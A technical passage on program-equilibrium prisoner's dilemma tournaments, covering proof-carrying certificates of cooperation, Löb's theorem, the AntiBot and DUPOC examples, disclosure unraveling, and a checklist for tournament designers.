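An author who knows their honest program is unreadable would gain by defecting even if the program could match, since matching yields 1 + 2*q* and defecting yields 1 + 4*q*. These authors stay honest only for reasons outside the game, such as legal liability, reputation or principle. If those reasons are weak, the share of unreadable programs that are honest will shrink at any positive *q*.

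### If honest programs cannot match

The threshold of 1/3 holds only if honest programs defect when the lenient program defects. If they cooperate regardless, the lenient program gets 5 points by defecting against them and 3 by cooperating. It then scores 2 points less by cooperating with an honest program and 1 point less by cooperating with a defector, so cooperating lowers its payoff whatever the base rate.

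Suppose a fraction *m* of the honest unreadable programs match and the rest always cooperate. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, cooperating pays if

p ≥ 1/(4m − 1).

This threshold is 1/3 if all the honest unreadable programs match and 1/2 if three quarters do. If only half match, cooperating is worthwhile only when every unreadable program is honest. In the example with 95 percent honest programs, where *p* is 49 percent, at least 76 percent of the honest unreadable programs must match for cooperating to be worthwhile.

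A rule-maker who counts honest authors' losses has a weaker reason to favor leniency when none of them match. Cooperating with an honest program then raises the two players' total payoff only from 5 to 6, so the rule-maker's threshold rises from 1/5 to 1/2, just above the 49 percent in that example.

A designer can estimate *m* by collecting complex programs that people wrote for ordinary purposes and playing each against a fully lenient program and a strict one. A program that matches cooperates with the lenient program and defects against the strict one. The estimate applies only to those two defaults, because honest programs don't have access to the result of the draw when the rate is somewhere in between.

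## Letting honest complex programs prove that they cooperate

A programmer who writes an honest complex program usually knows why it cooperates, even if another program can't work this out in time. The programmer can write the reason down as a formal proof, called a certificate, and submit it with the program. The other program then only has to check the proof.

Checking a proof takes far less computation than finding one. With an alphabet of 100 characters, a search that tries every string could need about 10²⁰⁰⁰ checks to find a 1,000-character proof, but only one check is needed if the author supplies the proof.

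A defector cannot supply a valid certificate, because a sound proof system cannot prove that a defector cooperates. Certificates can therefore distinguish `worker` from its cooperative twin, which no penalty on computation can do.

### Proof-carrying code

The technique comes from computer security. Necula and Lee's *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (1996) used it to let the core of an operating system run programs from untrusted sources. Necula's *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997) extended it to code that people add to a programming language's built-in software.

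The user of the code publishes a safety policy, which states what a program may do. The author writes a program and a proof that it obeys the policy. The user's computer checks the proof once and can then run the program repeatedly without further checks. The user needs to trust only the policy and a simple checker, not the author. If someone tampers with the program or the proof, the check usually fails, and if it still succeeds, the altered program also obeys the policy.

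Loops are the hard part, because a checker can't follow every pass through a long loop. Necula has the author state an invariant, which is a fact that holds each time the loop starts again. Here is how that works for a cooperative version of `counter`:

```
def friendly_counter(other):
    x = SEED                  # SEED is even
    for i in range(N):        # invariant: x is even
        x = x + 2
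    if x % 2 == 0:
        return COOPERATE
    return DEFECT
```

The certificate has to prove that `SEED` is even, that adding 2 to an even number gives an even number, and that the program cooperates if `x` is even at the end. The checker does the same small amount of work no matter how many times the loop runs.

The twin of `worker` is harder to certify. Nobody knows a useful invariant for a good hash function, so the certificate would have to record the whole run. At a million rounds per second and 1,000 characters per round, 9.8 seconds of computation would fill about 10 billion characters, and checking them would take longer than running the program. Cryptographers can compress such a record into a short proof, but producing one takes much longer than the original run. Trusting the proof also requires assuming that forging one takes more computation than anyone can perform.

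### What the certificate should claim

Necula's policies cover things like which parts of memory a program may read. Cooperation is harder to specify because it depends on the opponent. A program that provably cooperates with everyone is easy to certify but also easy to exploit. A certificate that covers only one opponent is safer, but the program's author needs a new one for each opponent.

Entrants in the 2013 tournament looked for a claim between these extremes. Before the deadline, one participant suggested calling a program "reasonable" if it provably cooperates with every program that it can prove is reasonable. Programs would supply the proof themselves, with its length limited to perhaps a thousand instructions. Another participant objected that the definition doesn't pick out a single group, because a program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself could also count as reasonable.

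In the discussion of *Prisoner's dilemma tournament results*, a participant proposed that the organizer's software check programs' claims about themselves, so that every entrant could rely on those claims. Claims such as "I always cooperate" would be easy to prove. The participant thought Rice's theorem ruled out "I will cooperate with anyone who cooperates with me", because no program can recognize every cooperator. A more promising claim was "I will cooperate with any opponent that can prove it cooperates with everyone making this same claim", but someone would first have to deal with the circularity of a claim that refers to itself.

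Logic can deal with it. Call a program *fair* if it cooperates with every program that comes with a valid certificate of fairness. The definition refers to itself, but the method that produces the self-referential sentence Ψ in the proof of Löb's theorem also works here. An honest author can then put a short test in front of existing code:

```
def gated(other, certificate):     # the certificate came with other
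    if check(certificate, "other is fair"):
        return COOPERATE
    return original_program(other)
```

The proof that `gated` is fair covers only the test and the line after it, even if `original_program` has a million lines. When two gated programs meet, each checks the other's certificate and cooperates. No program that would defect against `gated` can pass the test, because any opponent with a valid certificate is fair and therefore cooperates with `gated`, which also has a certificate.

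The rules have to fix the exact wording of the claim, because a program can't recognize every logically equivalent version of it. The participant who proposed the circular sentence noticed this and suggested that entrants publish their wordings and agree on one before the contest.

In 2013, a participant suggested that everyone begin their program with the same 117 characters, which would make it cooperate with any program that began the same way. Another participant pointed out that a program could include those characters and still not cooperate, for example by redefining "true" as "false". A proof of cooperation has to cover what the whole program does, so this trick would make the proof invalid.

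The gate suits programs whose complexity has nothing to do with whether they should cooperate with a certified opponent. But purchasing software that must calculate whether a deal is worthwhile can't commit to cooperating until it finishes, so the gate doesn't suit it, and its author has to prove something about the calculation itself.

### When each program waits for the other

When two DUPOCs meet, a proof about either one depends on what the other does. Löb's theorem still provides a proof that they cooperate, and Critch and colleagues point out that both searches end immediately if the programs try this proof first. A program's author can therefore supply it as the first candidate without changing the result.

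The argument fails if the programs check only the supplied proof, although removing the search would be simpler. Suppose A accepts only the file that B's author supplied, and B accepts only the file from A's author. A direct proof that A cooperates has to show that B's file passes A's check, so A's file must be longer than B's. B's file must likewise be longer than A's, which is impossible. Löb's theorem avoids this because a DUPOC cooperates if *any* short enough proof exists, so the argument need not describe a particular file.

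A DUPOC that accepts certificates should therefore keep its search as a fallback, though nobody could run the full search in practice. A certificate of fairness avoids the problem because it doesn't mention the opponent's file. Critch and colleagues conjecture that two DUPOCs with a smarter search could cooperate on an ordinary computer, and ask how much their code could differ before this stopped working.

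They also describe a version for organizations, called a cooperative affidavit. Two institutions inspect each other's policies, culture and staff, and find that each will cooperate once it knows the other will. They then sign a prediction that both will cooperate, with the inspection records attached. Each reads it, concludes that the other will cooperate, and cooperates too. The affidavit is not a contract and adds no penalties, so it works only if each institution correctly judged how the other responds.

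### When a certificate is worth its cost

If an honest complex program can match the lenient program's move, its author should supply a certificate when the cost per meeting, *d*, is less than the loss from an inconclusive inspection:

(1 − *q*)(R − P).

With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, this limit is 2(1 − *q*), or 1 point at *q* = 1/2. If the program can't match and always cooperates, the limit rises to 3(1 − *q*). If only a fifth of opponents can't read the program, the limit is a fifth as high.

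An author who is willing to defect can submit an opaque defector, which gets 1 + 4*q*, instead of a certified cooperator, which gets 3 − *d*. Certifying is better only if *q* is below (2 − *d*)/4, half the leniency rate at which a committed honest author would stop certifying.

| Cost of certificate per game (*d*) | A committed honest author certifies if *q* is below | Certifying beats opaque defection if *q* is below |
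|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.475 |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 1.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

A designer who wants to deter opportunists should use the last column.

The lenient program also gains (1 − *q*)(R − P) from the certificate. At *q* = 1/2, each player gains 1 point per game, so a certificate that costs 1.5 points per game isn't worthwhile for its author alone, but it is for the two players together, who gain 2 points in total. The lenient program's owner, or whoever runs the game, could profitably pay part of the cost.

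Certificates are getting easier to write. Duclaux and colleagues took about two months to build their Lean proofs, and AI agents wrote most of the code. Much of that work went into general results that later authors can reuse. With those in place, analyzing all 78 pairings of twelve programs took about 20,000 lines, or roughly 250 per pairing. To trust the results, a reader has to check ten definitions rather than the proofs. But these programs are only a few lines long, so the figures are weak evidence of how much work it would take to certify a million lines of purchasing software without a gate.

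### What a missing certificate reveals

In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each analyzed sellers who can prove the quality of their goods but can't fake the proof. Suppose five sellers have goods worth 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100. If all stay silent, buyers will pay the average value of 50, so the sellers with goods worth 75 and 100 prove their quality. The average for the remaining three is then 25, so the seller with goods worth 50 also provides proof. That lowers the average to 12.5, so the seller with goods worth 25 does the same. Only the seller with goods worth 0 stays silent, so buyers can infer that a silent seller's goods are worthless.

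Suppose every program either cooperates or defects. If certificates take no effort to produce, every honest author supplies one, so any program without a certificate is a defector. The lenient program can then defect against every program without one and not harm any honest author.

This conclusion fails if some honest authors can't easily certify that their programs cooperate. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 programs are honest and 100 are defectors. All the defectors and 180 of the honest programs are unreadable, and some of those 180 now come with certificates.

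| Honest unreadable programs with certificates | Chance that an unreadable program without one is honest |
|---|---|
| 0% | 64% |
| 50% | 47% |
| 70% | 35% |
| 80% | 26% |
| 95% | 8% |

If honest programs match, cooperating with an unreadable program is worthwhile as long as its chance of being honest is at least 1/3. The lenient program should therefore become strict toward programs without certificates once about 72 percent of the honest unreadable programs have certificates. About 50 honest programs would then still lack one, and each would drop from 3 points to 1 because other authors were able to get certificates. A rule-maker who counts these losses would wait until 86 percent had certificates.

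Unraveling may also never start. If the lenient program always cooperates after an inconclusive inspection, honest authors gain nothing from a certificate, so few will supply one. The absence of a certificate is then almost no evidence of intent. Some authors may have written their programs before the certificate format existed. A designer should find out how many honest authors could have supplied a certificate before treating its absence as evidence of defection.

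### Cooperation that depends on a failed search

Some honest programs cooperate only because a search of theirs finds nothing. To certify such a program, its author has to prove that the search fails. Duclaux and colleagues use AntiBot to show that this proof can be too long for the budget of the search itself:

```
def antibot_k(other):
    if proof_search(k, "antibot_k defects against antibot_k"):
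        return COOPERATE
    return DEFECT
```

Suppose that whenever a search with budget *k* fails, a proof of at most *k* symbols shows what the program does as a result. Suppose also that AntiBot plays against a copy of itself.

1. AntiBot's search fails and it defects, for the same reason as `proof_dodger_k`: finding a proof of its defection would make it cooperate.
2. By the assumption, a proof of at most *k* symbols shows that AntiBot defects.
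3. That is exactly the proof AntiBot was searching for, so its search would have succeeded. This contradicts step 1.

The assumption is therefore false, and some failed searches have no certificate that fits within their own budget.

AntiBot is a defector, but the same difficulty can affect a cooperator. CupodTrollBot cooperates with DUPOC(*k*) only because its search for a proof that DUPOC(*k*) is CUPOD(*k*) fails. If DUPOC(*k*) can prove within *k* symbols that CupodTrollBot cooperates, both programs cooperate. Otherwise, DUPOC(*k*) exploits CupodTrollBot.

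Nobody knows which happens, because the answer depends on an open problem about the proof system. If CupodTrollBot's search succeeded, the system would have proved that two different programs are identical. A few more lines would refute this, giving a contradiction only slightly longer than *k*. Proving that CupodTrollBot cooperates is therefore closely tied to proving that the system has no contradiction of about that length. Duclaux and colleagues call this the bounded consistency problem, the question of whether the system can prove, in about *n* symbols, that none of its proofs of up to *n* symbols ends in a contradiction.

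Logicians have narrowed the range of possible proof lengths. *The Consistency of Arithmetic* (2018) describes the two main results for Peano Arithmetic, the standard formal theory of whole numbers, on which Duclaux and colleagues build their system. Friedman proved that the shortest such proof has at least *n*^ε symbols for some positive number ε, and Pudlák proved that its length is at most polynomial in *n*. Pudlák's *Incompleteness in the finite domain* (2016) reports an upper bound proportional to *n* for certain other theories. These results don't settle whether about *n* symbols are enough in the system DUPOC uses.

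The polynomial upper bound means a designer can avoid writing an exponentially long certificate that checks every string the search might try. CupodTrollBot's author can instead prove that the system has no short contradiction and add a few lines. *Reflection principles, propositional proof systems, and theories* (2020) states that a program can write such consistency proofs in polynomial time. DUPOC could therefore recognize CupodTrollBot as a cooperator if it accepted certificates much longer than *k*.

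How much longer the certificate must be matters in practice. If a search budget of *k* required a certificate of *k*² symbols, a budget of 10,000 would require 100 million symbols, which a computer can store and check, but a budget of a billion would require 10¹⁸, which is far too many. A program should therefore keep its searches short if others need to certify facts about the ones that fail.

The author also can't write one certificate that covers every budget. *On Formally Undecidable Propositions of Nondeterministic Complexity and Related Classes* (2026) explains why. The statement that the system has no contradiction of up to *n* symbols is itself about as many symbols long as *n* has digits. If the system could prove this statement for all *n* at once, it could prove each case in about that many symbols, but Friedman's lower bound rules out such short proofs for large *n*. A certificate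 that CupodTrollBot(*k*) cooperates with DUPOC(*k*) for every *k* would imply the general statement, so the author needs a new certificate whenever *k* changes.

The polynomial bound may also fail if a program searches in a stronger proof system than the checker uses. Pudlák conjectures that a theory T has no polynomial-length proofs of this kind about the stronger theory that adds "T is consistent" as an axiom. A rule-maker can avoid this problem by requiring everyone to use the same proof system.

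CupodTrollBot is an odd program, but the problem affects others too. Of the 78 pairings that Duclaux and colleagues studied, nine depend on whether a proof of this kind fits within the proof budget. If none fits, one program cooperates and the other defects in all nine. A version of PrudentBot with a proof budget is also affected, because it has to prove that its opponent defects against DefectBot. PrudentBot defects against DefectBot only because a search fails, so two copies of PrudentBot defect on each other if the proof of that failure doesn't fit.

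An honest author can often avoid the problem by replacing the search with a test that always returns an answer, such as a direct comparison of two texts, because the result is easy to certify.

### A design checklist

**What to require**

1. Publish the exact claim, the proof system and the checker before authors write their programs. The claim should concern the program's action in the real game, and fairness is a good default.
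2. Keep the certificate in a separate file. In Duclaux and colleagues' system, a proof is longer than the encoded program it describes, so a program can't contain its own certificate.
3. Accept supplied proofs of cooperation only. A supplied proof of defection could make two CUPODs that were cooperating defect on each other.
4. Test the checker by attaching the certificate of `friendly_counter` to the original `counter`, which defects. Then change one return statement in a certified program. The checker should reject both.

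**What budget to allow for checking**

5. Limit the check by steps rather than seconds, so that authors can run it themselves and know that it will pass.
6. If possible, have the organizer check each certificate once before the games begin. If the programs have to do it, the check reduces the time left for simulation. With a ten-second limit and half a second of overhead, a one-second check leaves 8.5 seconds, so a defector that runs for nine seconds can now escape.
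7. Defect if a certificate is invalid or too long. Otherwise, a defector could attach a worthless certificate just to use up that second. An honest author can avoid this penalty by running the checker before submitting.
8. Allow certificates to be much longer than the proofs that programs search for themselves, and publish the limit.

**What leniency to keep for programs without certificates**

9. Estimate what a certificate costs a typical honest author per game, and keep *q* below (2 − *d*)/4. At a cost of 0.4 points, *q* should be below 0.4.
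10. Keep *q* above zero while many honest authors have no affordable way to certify. Record how programs without certificates behave, and become strict if fewer than a third of them turn out to be honest. Use a higher threshold if many honest programs cooperate even when the lenient program defects.
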